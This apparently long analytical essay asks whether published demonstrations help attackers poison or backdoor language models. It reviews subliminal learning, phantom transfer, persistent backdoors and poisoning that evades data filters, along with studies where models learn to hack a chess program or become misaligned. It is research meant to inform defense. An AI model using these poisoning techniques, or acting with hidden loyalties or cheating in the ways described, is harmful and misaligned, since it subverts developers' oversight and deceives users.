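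Another inductive backdoor gives a model a bias related to Israel. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) found only two internal features that consistently controlled this bias, both specialized in Hebrew text and Israel-related content. The other backdoors in the study shared a more general switch between modes of behavior. The paper concludes that inductive backdoors work more like a narrow, targeted bias, which is closer to what an attacker with a specific goal would want.

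Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested how well a builder can choose the target of such a bias. They made datasets meant to create a liking for 30 public figures and measured how often the trained models named the targeted figure as a favorite. The method worked for many of the 30, but the strength of the effect was unpredictable. Models tended to pick up a liking more easily for people they already favored, though this pattern was faint in the largest model. With two other targets, Ronald Reagan and Catholicism, which one worked better depended on the model. After training toward each target, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12% of the time, while Gemma-4-12B named them 6% and 38% of the time.

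The bias also spread to related targets. Models trained to like Catholicism, for example, often named Christianity or Eastern Orthodoxy instead. In a version with a trigger, mentioning Reagan was supposed to bring out the liking for Catholicism. It did, but mentioning the United States also did so to a lesser degree. When the researchers swapped the two, making Catholicism the trigger and Reagan the target, the attack worked much less well. Nobody has explained why, so an attacker would have to find out by trial which combinations work.

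In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), the students' training data contain neither the trigger nor the behavior, whereas the student in the homeopathic learning experiments at least saw the name Michael. The researchers trained three teacher models to answer in French when the prompt gave a woman's name and in English otherwise. The teachers then wrote sequences of numbers, with no names and no French. Three students, built on the same base model as the teachers, each trained on about 90,000 of these sequences.

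| Prompt | French answers, teachers | French answers, students |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's name from the teachers' training | 95.5% | 23.5% |
| Woman's name new to the teachers | 95.1% | 20.2% |
| Man's name, or no name | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The students had almost no false activations, and they had clearly learned a general rule about women's names. The success rate was much less impressive, ranging from 15.0% to 38.8% across the three students. The authors don't know why transfer is strong in some setups and weak in others.

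The 23.5% also depends on a form of training that many attackers could not arrange. At each step, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which contain far more information than the text alone. When the researchers used only the text, they needed 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many. The student gave no French answers until it had seen about 3.4 million sequences. Its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and fell to 8.5% by the end. An outsider who slips text into a dataset would also have only the text to work with. Dubiński and colleagues say their results prove that such transfer is possible, but do not show how much it matters in real training.

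The researchers also transferred a tendency to cheat. They steered a teacher model to hack a chess program instead of playing fairly, then trained students on its number sequences. The students tried to hack the program in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The rate is higher than for the French backdoor, perhaps because the original model already cheated sometimes and the student didn't have to learn to do it only under a certain condition.

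### Does more sophisticated behavior need more poison?

The behaviors that worry people most are more elaborate than answering in French. An attacker might want a model that serves one politician's interests, hides this during tests and adapts its methods to the situation. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* leaves open whether more complex behaviors require more poisoned data. *AI Integrity* (2026) says it is unclear whether poisoned pretraining data could instill sophisticated loyalties. Such loyalties may require precise changes, and the attacker can't control which poisoned documents survive filtering or what the model learns from them.

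Some results suggest that more complex behaviors take more training data to instill. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that a backdoor with a fixed phrase was complete after about 900 training samples, while a more complex behavior in a narrow context took about 60,000 to reach roughly 70%. The result for the command-line agent with a rare trigger is consistent with this, since a dose that was enough to teach gibberish had almost no effect on it.

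Other results point in the opposite direction. The 90 answers about Hitler, 2.9% of that training set, produced a whole persona with opinions on subjects that the data never mentioned. In another attack that Li and colleagues tested, 20 poisoned examples out of 440 taught models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, with success rates of 56–96%.

One possible explanation is that how hard a behavior is to train depends less on how sophisticated it looks than on how much of it the model already contains. GPT-4.1 presumably knew a great deal about Hitler from its pretraining, so the 90 answers only had to point to him. Likewise, a model that refuses harmful requests may still know how to answer them. *Beyond Owls*, by Dubiński and colleagues, offers some support. They tried to pass on a skill that no model could have had already, predicting the output of a small random neural network.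 The teacher needed 50,000 explicit examples to learn it, and a student trained only on the teacher's unrelated text learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about their content. Counting letters, which the model could already do to some extent, though badly, was much easier to pass on. Ordinary text from a teacher that was good at it raised a student's accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, with only 11,000 examples.

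If this explanation is right, training a model to act like a familiar kind of villain would take few poisoned examples. Training it to follow a precise set of instructions would take many, because the model would have to learn the attacker's arbitrary choices from those examples. No number of examples would produce a behavior that is beyond the model's abilities. But the explanation rests on studies with different models, training methods and definitions of success, and most of them didn't look for the smallest number of poisoned examples that works. A proper test would take one model and one training process, rank several behaviors by complexity in advance, and find that minimum for each.

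## Does the effect survive another developer's training process?

Even a carefully measured minimum holds only for the training process used to measure it, and an outside attacker does not know which process the developer will use. The developer may start from a different model than the one the attacker tried, use other settings, such as a different learning rate or optimizer (the algorithm that turns errors on the training data into changes to the parameters), and train further on clean data afterward. So the attacker needs poison that works across starting models and settings and produces behavior that persists through later training.

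The attacker's problem, as set out earlier, combined all of this in a single training process $W$. Written out, the model that users receive is

$$M = \delta\big(A_\lambda(\theta_0,\; D\cup P)\big)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $A_\lambda$ is training with settings $\lambda$, and $\delta$ is any later training. An outsider controls only the poisoned examples $P$. Suppose the poison works on half of the models the developer might start from and under 60% of the likely settings, and the behavior survives later training half of the time. If these chances are independent, the attack succeeds only 15% of the time.

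Attackers with more access have fewer of these problems. Someone who publishes a backdoored model has chosen $\theta_0$ and $\lambda$, so the backdoor only needs to persist. A customer who fine-tunes a model through a company's service knows the starting model and can try again if the result disappoints.

Researchers who run the whole experiment may need none of the three properties. They can show that a phenomenon exists with one combination of model and settings, and they can measure it as soon as training ends. In their study of how to train model organisms, Wang and colleagues write that researchers usually train only to install the behavior. They propose a stricter standard, but it does not cover transfer or persistence either. Researchers did build some model organisms specifically to test persistence through safety training, and these are an exception to the claim that demonstrations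 rarely supply what an attacker needs.

### Subliminal learning and the shared starting model

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, would be very attractive to an attacker if it worked on any model, because a reader cannot see anything wrong with the data. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the main experiment. They told a teacher model that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats. When they asked the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each, it named cats more often than before fine-tuning, although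 its training data never mentioned them.

Cloud's team found no such transfer between models that started training from different random parameters. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes the team's theoretical explanation that, under suitable conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher if the two started from the same parameters.

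A short calculation shows why. Suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's parameters from $\theta_0$ by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters, for some input such as a list of numbers. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

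$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J\,\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\Delta_S \approx \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves toward the teacher, or stays put if the trait doesn't affect the output, whatever the input is about. A student that starts from different parameters has a different matrix of derivatives, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to the trait, so the product can be positive or negative. The calculation covers one small step, while real students take many steps on sampled text, so it makes the effect plausible but doesn't predict its size.

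### What carries the signal?

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for the trait inside the two models. They measured how the instruction shifts the teacher's activations on average:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(\text{trait instruction}, x) - h(\text{neutral instruction}, x)\big]$$

When they removed this direction from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote numbers, the student picked up almost none of the trait, even though the teacher still had its instruction. The student acquired the trait when they dropped the instruction and added the direction. Training had given the student a similar direction.

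This suggests why the effect needs a shared model. Adding the direction has some effects related to cats, which other models would also detect, and some accidental effects specific to one model. Filtering the data removes the effects related to cats but leaves the accidental ones. In line with this, steering the model OLMo toward a trait made it better at predicting its own numbers but worse at predicting those that another model, Qwen, had written with the same trait.

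The explanation also limits which traits an attacker could pass on. Blank's team tried 16 animals with Qwen. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the direction never made the model name the animal, and the students did not learn to prefer them. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student can also acquire a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher had.

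Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested the role of accidental connections by adding random noise to a model's parameters and using the noisy version as both teacher and student. The noise made the shift in preference 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. If meaningful associations carried the signal, the noise should have weakened it. They disagree with Blank's team on one point, finding that students imitated the steering direction only when their teachers had been steered directly, not when the teachers had been given a written instruction.

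Accidental connections would also explain why shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroyed the signal in earlier experiments. If so, a developer who routinely rewrites contributed data might remove the poison without knowing it was there. But rewriting may not work for every model. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, and these still produced 40–92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models.

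### The same starting model with different settings

Even a student with the right starting model may not show the effect. LoRA, the method studied in Nief's paper, trains an adapter whose size is set by its rank. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, but the best rank varied by animal, from 8 for cats to 64 for eagles. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the parameters.

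It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that tells a model who it is. The untrained Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with an adapter of rank 32, the results were:

| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Answers naming wolves |
|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | the same | 50.4% |
| "You are Qwen…" | none | 12.9% |
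| "You are ChatGPT…" | the same | 95.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 0.7% |

An attacker who only contributes data chooses neither the adapter nor either of these prompts.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact of adapter training. Blank's team likewise saw no effect with full fine-tuning in three models, or with plain gradient descent. The effect required an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which scales the step for each parameter separately. Without this scaling, a few parameters with very large gradients overwhelm the small but consistent signal in the gradients.

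Later experiments show that neither condition is strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues obtained the effect with plain gradient descent and full fine-tuning in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, though plain gradient descent required a much higher learning rate. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* (Feng, 2026) reports the effect at all adapter ranks and with full fine-tuning, given the right learning rate and enough data. Calling the effect an artifact is therefore too strong, but because it depends on the learning rate, it is of little help to an attacker who can't set that rate.

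Results differ even for the same model. Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe, who searched for good settings for each model, got Llama 3.1 students that named the target animal almost every time. *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training* (2026) links the survival of a subliminal trait to two things an outsider can't observe: the running averages of earlier gradients that optimizers such as Adam keep, and the training that follows.

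Nief's team does point out that many commercial fine-tuning services use adapters, so the favorable conditions are not exotic.

### A different starting model

Tang and colleagues also tested the shared-model condition. They used families of small models that differ in known ways, such as their initial random parameters or the order of their pretraining data, and trained many students with varied settings. They trained control students on numbers from unbiased models and counted how many other students were more likely than every control to name the target animal.

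| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

In the third row, chance would rarely have put more than about 2% of students above every control, so a shared starting model is not necessary, though it makes a large difference. One student in that row gained 61.1 points, but the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability, which a developer would probably notice.

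The condition matters less when distillation uses the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which passed a preference for bears between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, some with billions of parameters. Swapping teacher and student could change the result considerably. The smallest Pythia model passed the preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little of it from any of them.

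Misalignment can also transfer this way. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had student models write their own answers to harmless prompts while a misaligned teacher only scored the tokens. These students became more misaligned than students trained on the teacher's text, although teacher and student shared a starting model in these experiments. An attacker could exploit this if a developer chose the attacker's compromised model as a teacher.

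Traits seem to transfer between models more easily through meaningful text than through numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports transferring a liking for New York City or Stalin between model families through normal-looking text, and the phantom transfer attack by Draganov and colleagues also works without a shared starting model.

### Published attacks under new conditions

Security researchers had run into the same problem with image classifiers. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum et al., 2021; first released in 2020) re-created the original tests of four well-known attacks, which aimed to make a classifier mislabel either one chosen image or any image carrying a small patch. In 100 random trials per attack, success rates ranged from 69% to 92%, so the attacks did work under conditions like their inventors'.

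The researchers then changed one condition at a time. Two of the attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, had been tested only on models trained with the Adam optimizer and without data augmentation, which routinely flips and crops training images at random. With a more common optimizer and augmentation, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and convex polytope's from 88% to 19%. Feature collision worked only 7% of the time when the target image was flipped horizontally.

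Finally, Schwarzschild and colleagues put six attacks through a common benchmark, with a strict limit on how much the poisoned images could differ from the originals. In the fine-tuning tests, 25 of 2,500 images were poisoned, and the victim was either the model the attacker had used to prepare them or one he had never seen. In another test, the victim trained from scratch on a larger set with 500 poisoned images. The success rates on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, were:

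| Attack | Original setup | Fine-tuning, known model | Fine-tuning, unseen models | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | – | 26% |

Bullseye polytope's success rate fell by nine tenths when the victim's model changed. On a second, harder set of images, no attack succeeded more than 10.5% of the time against unseen models. When the victim's model was trained from scratch on that set, however, Bullseye polytope succeeded 44% of the time and Witches' Brew 32%. These were the two newest attacks, so attacks were apparently improving.

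The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. It covers small image classifiers and attacks from around 2018 to 2020, and its percentages don't apply to language models. But it shows that a high success rate in a security paper could depend as heavily on the paper's own setup as subliminal learning does.

### Persistence through later training

About a third of the papers that Fendley and colleagues reviewed tested whether a backdoor persists through fine-tuning. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) made persistence the explicit goal. Their attacker trains a backdoor into a model that labels the sentiment of film reviews, then releases the model without knowing how users will fine-tune it. Users fine-tune it first on clean reviews, then on programming and math problems mixed with more clean reviews.

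Cui and colleagues compared two ways of optimizing the trigger. One aimed only at success when the model is released. The other aimed to make clean training reinforce the backdoor instead of erasing it. The attack success rates were:

| Model | Trigger optimized for | At release | After clean reviews | After programming and math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | success at release | 100% | 91% | 15% |
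| Qwen2.5-0.5B | persistence | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | success at release | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | persistence | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | success at release | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | persistence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two kinds of trigger perform equally well at release, so a paper that tests them only then cannot distinguish them. The final column somewhat favors the attacker, because the clean reviews in the last round help preserve the backdoor along with the original skill. Without them, the attack's success rate in the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67%. That model's math accuracy was also only 41%, compared with 59% for one without a backdoor, which might make users suspicious. All three models are tiny by current standards, and the attacker controls the first round of training.

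*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its system prompt. After the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of sorting news articles, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles almost exactly as well as one that had never been compromised.

The command-line agent built by Hu and colleagues is a harder test because their attacker contributes only pretraining documents. The attacker does not know the model's architecture or how it will later be trained, and the documents never contain the chat format that the developer uses. The clean training had three stages: fine-tuning on example conversations, preference training and reinforcement learning. The last two did little to weaken the backdoor. After fine-tuning, the largest model's success rate was 92.0% with the file-path trigger and 13.1% with the rare string, close to the final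 rates given earlier.

Before the first of these stages, the success rate was low because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents act. Clean training therefore made the backdoor more effective, and a developer who had tested only the pretrained model would probably have missed it. The result still depended on how the attacker wrote the poisoned documents. When Hu's team wrote them another way, success with the file path was only 3.2%. The attack worked even though the attacker did not know the developer's training recipe, but the team tested only one family of models and one sequence of training stages, so nobody knows how many other recipes it would survive.

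Emergent misalignment looks much less durable. Askin and colleagues misaligned models with bad answers from one of 12 combinations of subject and task, such as medical advice or summaries of financial texts. They then fine-tuned each model on good answers from a single combination. In most cases, this second round of training brought misalignment close to zero on a broad set of prompts, even when the good answers differed from the bad ones in both subject and task. Some misalignment may remain hidden, as it did after similar training in the *Conditional misalignment* experiments, though the rate there was very low.

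Security researchers therefore have better evidence on persistence, although much of it comes from small models and a few training sequences. They have less of an advantage on transfer between models. Hu's attacker poisons pretraining and so doesn't have to guess the starting model, and the older image attacks mostly failed on unfamiliar models. The bad-advice datasets that Turner and colleagues built as a demonstration misaligned all nine models they tried, although nobody had optimized the datasets for transfer. But those models trained only on bad advice, which an outsider cannot arrange.

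## Do demonstrations show attackers which ideas are worth developing?

Most model organisms are poor tools for attackers. Demonstrations might still help attackers by showing which of many conceivable attacks is worth developing, even if someone else has to do the optimizing. Testing a demonstration's own data as an attack would not reveal this kind of help.

### Ideas, attention and data

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the types it describes are relevant to this argument. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and merely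 demonstrating that a bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will succeed in building one. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to ideas or data that are already public. There are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces what Bostrom calls a "vast search task", and learning which ones other people take seriously makes the search easier.

A demonstration of misalignment can create an idea hazard and an attention hazard with hardly any data hazard. The finding that training on insecure code can make a model broadly malicious fits in one sentence, and an attacker can learn from it without downloading the 6,000 examples. Many teams do publish their data and code, but these are suited to their own experiments. When Bowen's team reduced the amount of poisoned data in a version of the "Sleeper Agents" dataset to what an attacker might manage, most of the OpenAI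 models they tested did not acquire the backdoor.

*Training Natural Schemers* defends its recipe by arguing that every ingredient is already public. The attention hazard also bears on this defense, since further discussion of a public idea can, in Bostrom's view, still do harm by making the idea more salient. But he only catalogues ways information can be harmful, and leaves open how common or serious the harms are.

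A simple model gives a sense of how much direction could be worth. Suppose each untested idea has a probability $p$ of working under the attacker's conditions and costs $c$ to try, and that the ideas succeed or fail independently. If he tries one after another, he can expect to spend $c/p$ before one works. Now a demonstration raises the probability for one idea to $q$. If he tries that idea first, he spends $c$, and with probability $1-q$ he is back where he started. His expected saving is

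$$\frac{c}{p}-\left[c+(1-q)\frac{c}{p}\right]=c\left(\frac{q}{p}-1\right).$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each attempt takes an attacker a month and one idea in 50 works, so he can expect to search for 50 months. A demonstration that raises one idea's chance of working to 30% would save him 14 months on average, while one that raises it to only 3% would save about two weeks.

In this model, Bostrom's idea hazard adds an entry to the attacker's list, an attention hazard moves a known entry toward the top, and a data hazard lowers $c$. The conditions of a demonstration matter even to someone who wants only the idea, because $q$ may be hardly higher than $p$ if the effect appeared under conditions that the attacker can't reproduce. A published negative result can even make $q$ lower than $p$.

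### A precedent from computer memory

Rowhammer is a well-documented case from computer security in which one team demonstrated an effect and another turned it into attacks. It is a flaw in DRAM, the main memory of most computers, which stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in rows. If a program accesses a row often enough in quick succession, cells in neighboring rows leak charge and some of their bits flip. The program can then change data it has no permission to touch.

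In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) tested 129 memory modules from three major manufacturers and caused errors in 110, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. They also wrote a short program that needs no special privileges. In tests on one memory module, the program flipped between 16,000 and 23,000 bits when run on each of three Intel processors, and 59 when run on an AMD processor.

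The program was not yet an attack. Kim and colleagues ran it in a modified memory-testing environment that bypassed the usual translation of memory addresses, and they were trying to flip any bits, regardless of location. They believed that "some engineering effort" could turn the program into an attack that crashes a system or perhaps takes control of it. They left this for future work because they mainly wanted to understand and prevent the errors.

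In March 2015, less than a year after Kim's paper, Seaborn and Dullien (2015) published two exploits in *Exploiting the DRAM rowhammer bug to gain kernel privileges*, on the blog of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws. They write that they learned of the problem from Kim's paper, quote its remark about engineering effort, and say that they took on the task. They still had to find suitable rows on an ordinary computer and turn a flipped bit into new powers for the program that caused it. One exploit escaped from a sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted code. The other gave an ordinary program access to all of a Linux machine's memory. Of the 29 laptops they tested, 15 showed bit flips.

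The 2014 paper's contribution is less obvious, because specialists already knew that flipped bits could be dangerous. Seaborn and Dullien cite a 2003 paper on using random memory errors to escape from a Java virtual machine, another kind of restricted environment. The industry also knew about the flaw itself, since Intel had filed patent applications about it in 2012. The 2014 paper mainly contributed evidence that the flaw was widespread and that ordinary software could trigger it. In the model above, this evidence raised $q$ for an idea that some people already had, which makes the paper closer to an attention hazard than to an idea hazard.

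Even so, few people pursued the idea at first. According to the summary of a 2015 talk at the Black Hat security conference, *Exploiting the DRAM Rowhammer Bug to Gain Kernel Privileges*, most people still treated Rowhammer as a reliability problem after the paper came out. They seem to have thought an effect so dependent on chance would be impractical to exploit.

Rowhammer is an imperfect precedent for model organisms. Kim's team published its program, and Seaborn and Dullien started from it, so the paper gave them usable code as well as a direction. The team also tested chips that people had in their computers, whereas many model organisms are trained under conditions that an outsider would never encounter. For both reasons, Rowhammer was probably easier to develop into an attack than a typical model organism would be.

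The later history of the original Rowhammer paper gives some support to both sides. Mutlu, who co-wrote the paper, counts tens of works in *Retrospective* (2023) that built directly on it to develop attacks. Yet Heckel, Weissteiner and colleagues write in *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks* (2025) that there is no known case of anyone using Rowhammer for an attack outside academia. They analyzed 32 papers on such attacks and found problems including overestimated attacker capabilities and unrealistic scenarios. Grosse and colleagues had made much the same complaint about research on poisoning.

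*FLIPPYRAM* (Heckel, Fiedler and colleagues, 2026) measured how much engineering remained after a decade. Volunteers ran software that tried seven Rowhammer tools automatically, and they returned 1,006 sets of results from 822 computers. Bits flipped in 126 of the result sets, or 12.5%. In more than half, the software could not work out how the computer assigns addresses to its memory chips, information that most of the tools need. The researchers consider 12.5% high enough to make Rowhammer practical for attackers. But the study counted any flipped bit as a success, and a real attack needs a useful one. Finishing the attack, which the argument leaves to "someone else", can therefore take years of work.

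### From number lists to phantom transfer

Subliminal learning looked like a much weaker lead for attackers than Rowhammer when Cloud's team reported it in July 2025. A model could acquire a preference for owls by training on lists of numbers, but the effect failed when the numbers came from a different base model. Few developers would have a reason to train on lists of numbers anyway. An attacker who read the paper for ideas might well have dismissed this one, because the effect failed in the situation the attacker was likely to face. The scientific interest was considerable, and Nature published the work in April 2026, according to the reference list of *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026).

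By then, safety researchers had already turned the idea into an attack. Draganov and colleagues presented phantom transfer in February 2026 as a modification of subliminal learning for real-world conditions. The original effect did not transfer between models, and nobody knew whether this kind of data could be hidden in a standard training set. They wanted to close both gaps. They motivate the attack with the threat of secret loyalties, where a model covertly serves a particular actor's interests. The attack gives a model a positive bias toward a chosen target through ordinary-looking instruction data.

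The main experiments covered four targets (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom) and four students (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B). Gemma-3 and GPT-4.1 each generated a version of the poisoned data. The team asked each student about 50 variations of a question such as "Name your favorite president" and counted how often it named the target. This rate rose substantially in nearly every combination, but stayed near zero for students trained on clean data from the same sources.

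The team later added three students from other model generations and families, all trained on data written by Gemma-3. Two had very uneven results, as described earlier. The third, Llama-3.1-8B, named Reagan 74% of the time and Catholicism 40% of the time. When trained on clean data instead, none of the three ever named either target. These controls matter because a model might already have had these preferences, or might have picked them up from any training on short answers.

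Draganov and colleagues also report that the attack survived 11 defenses applied to the data. One of these was a control that removed a tenth of the examples at random. The others included checks for unusual word frequencies, filtering by another language model, rewriting every answer, and four methods that look for suspicious groups or outliers among numerical representations of the examples. The team gave some of the defenses far more information than a real defender would have. One filtering model received a full description of the attack and its target. Even so, the students continued to name the targets:

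| Student and target | A tenth removed at random | Filtered by the informed model | Every answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1, Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1, United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% |
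| GPT-4.1 Mini, United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Each figure is based on about 50 questions, so differences of about ten points could easily be chance. Averaged over all eight rows, the rate is 58% after random removal, 51% after filtering and 36% after rewriting. The team calls the reductions marginal, which seems fair for filtering, but rewriting removed more than a third of the effect on average and most of it in a few cases. Still, 36% is far above the rate in students trained on clean data, so no developer could rely on rewriting alone.

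The filters could catch other attacks. The informed model removed every poisoned example from two of Betley's datasets for inductive backdoors, and simpler filters caught a conventional backdoor with a strange trigger word. But on the phantom transfer data, no filter flagged more than 6% of the examples, about the same share as in clean data.

One defense, a small classifier, succeeded against one target. The team trained it on poisoned examples for the same four targets, which a real defender wouldn't have. After it filtered the data, GPT-4.1 Mini never named Stalin but still named the other targets 34–56% of the time. None of the 11 defenses worked consistently, but the evidence is weaker for this classifier and the four methods based on numerical representations, which the team tried with only one student. The researchers saw nothing suspicious in the samples, but they did not formally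 test whether human reviewers would. Audits of the trained models sometimes revealed that something was wrong, though less reliably when the attack had a trigger.

### How far the development went

Phantom transfer meets some of an attacker's requirements far better than the number lists did. It works on models that the attacker didn't use to write the data, and it has excellent input stealth. It does much worse on the amount of poison. The main experiments used only poisoned training data, and the version with a trigger still used 25,000 poisoned examples out of 50,000.

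The attack also depends on the percentage of poisoned data. A training set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. At that rate of 40%, an attacker would need 40,000 poisoned examples in a training set of 100,000. A vendor who supplies most of a developer's fine-tuning data might manage this. Someone who can plant only a few hundred examples could not, and would do better with the kind of backdoor Souly's team studied, which needs a roughly fixed number of documents.

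The strength of the effect is also hard to predict. It varies between students, and GPT-4.1 failed to produce effective pro-Stalin data, possibly because it would not adopt such a persona. The method produces short answers, so it suits only training sets where short answers are acceptable. The team did not test reinforcement learning.

The measured behavior is also fairly mild. The students named a favorite in five words or fewer, which is much less serious than covertly working for someone's interests. *AI Integrity*, a policy report on protecting AI systems from tampering, describes systematic political bias as the least worrying way to subvert a model, because standard evaluations detect it fairly easily. A bias that appears only after a trigger would be harder to find, and the triggered bias is probably the more important of the team's results.

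Phantom transfer draws mostly on the general idea from subliminal learning that harmless-looking data can carry a trait. The usual explanation of subliminal learning relies on a shared starting model, which phantom transfer doesn't need. Draganov and colleagues suggest instead that different models learn common associations in pretraining, so subtle patterns of wording point all of them toward the same target. They also tried to reproduce their effect by steering the teacher's activations directly, which Blank's team had found sufficient for number lists. The resulting data was openly favorable to the target but usually worked less well than the subtle data, which Draganov's team calls confusing. If the team's tentative explanation is right, the general idea was useful even though the original mechanism was of little use. An attacker could benefit from an idea without the details in the same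 way, although the people it helped here were not attackers.

Another follow-up extended subliminal learning in a way that interests attackers less. In October 2026, Dubiński and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the original study, asked whether more complex traits would transfer. Besides the conditional French answers and the cheating at chess, they had some success transferring the ability to predict a small random neural network's output, though a student could not learn this from the teacher's text alone. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for possible next words explained 38% of the variation in the network's output, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. In the chess experiment, students that learned from a cheating teacher's numbers won 43.2% of their games, and control students attempted to cheat in at most 7.3% of games. But teacher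 and student still always came from the same base model, the condition that makes the method awkward for an outsider.

### When does direction amount to uplift?

Uplift here means that attackers become more capable than they would otherwise have been. A demonstration provides uplift by showing attackers a direction only if the idea is new or newly credible to them, they pursue it, and they were not about to find it on their own. Otherwise, the demonstration has not helped them in this way, even if they later build an elegant attack.

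Subliminal learning is fairly novel, since fine-tuning on number lists is not an obvious way to change a model's favorite animal, but related ideas already existed. Davies and colleagues showed in 2025 that ordinary variations in a model's answers can encode information that a filter misses if it examines one example at a time. Draganov and colleagues rebuilt two of these attacks, and their informed filter removed every encoded example. An attacker who knew only the earlier work would therefore have had the general idea of hiding information in innocent answers, but not a version that survives a well-informed filter. The 2014 Rowhammer paper mainly made an existing idea credible.

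There is much less evidence that attackers have taken up these ideas. The first Nature referee predicted that emergent misalignment would prompt research on new poisoning attacks, and researchers have responded to demonstrations of this kind. The people who developed subliminal learning were safety researchers with stated safety motives. Draganov and colleagues published their code and acknowledge that someone could use the method to bias models for or against politicians, companies or demographic groups. Dubiński's team wanted to know whether misalignment could spread unnoticed through training data that models write for each other.

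Other researchers have used the idea to build defenses. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) proposes training a student on a suspect model's output and questioning the student, in the hope that the hidden behavior transfers faster than the tendency to conceal it. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) studies how to discover subliminal learning without supervision, and cites several earlier methods for finding the affected parts of a dataset or suppressing the trait. None of these papers reports that a malicious actor has used subliminal learning or phantom transfer.

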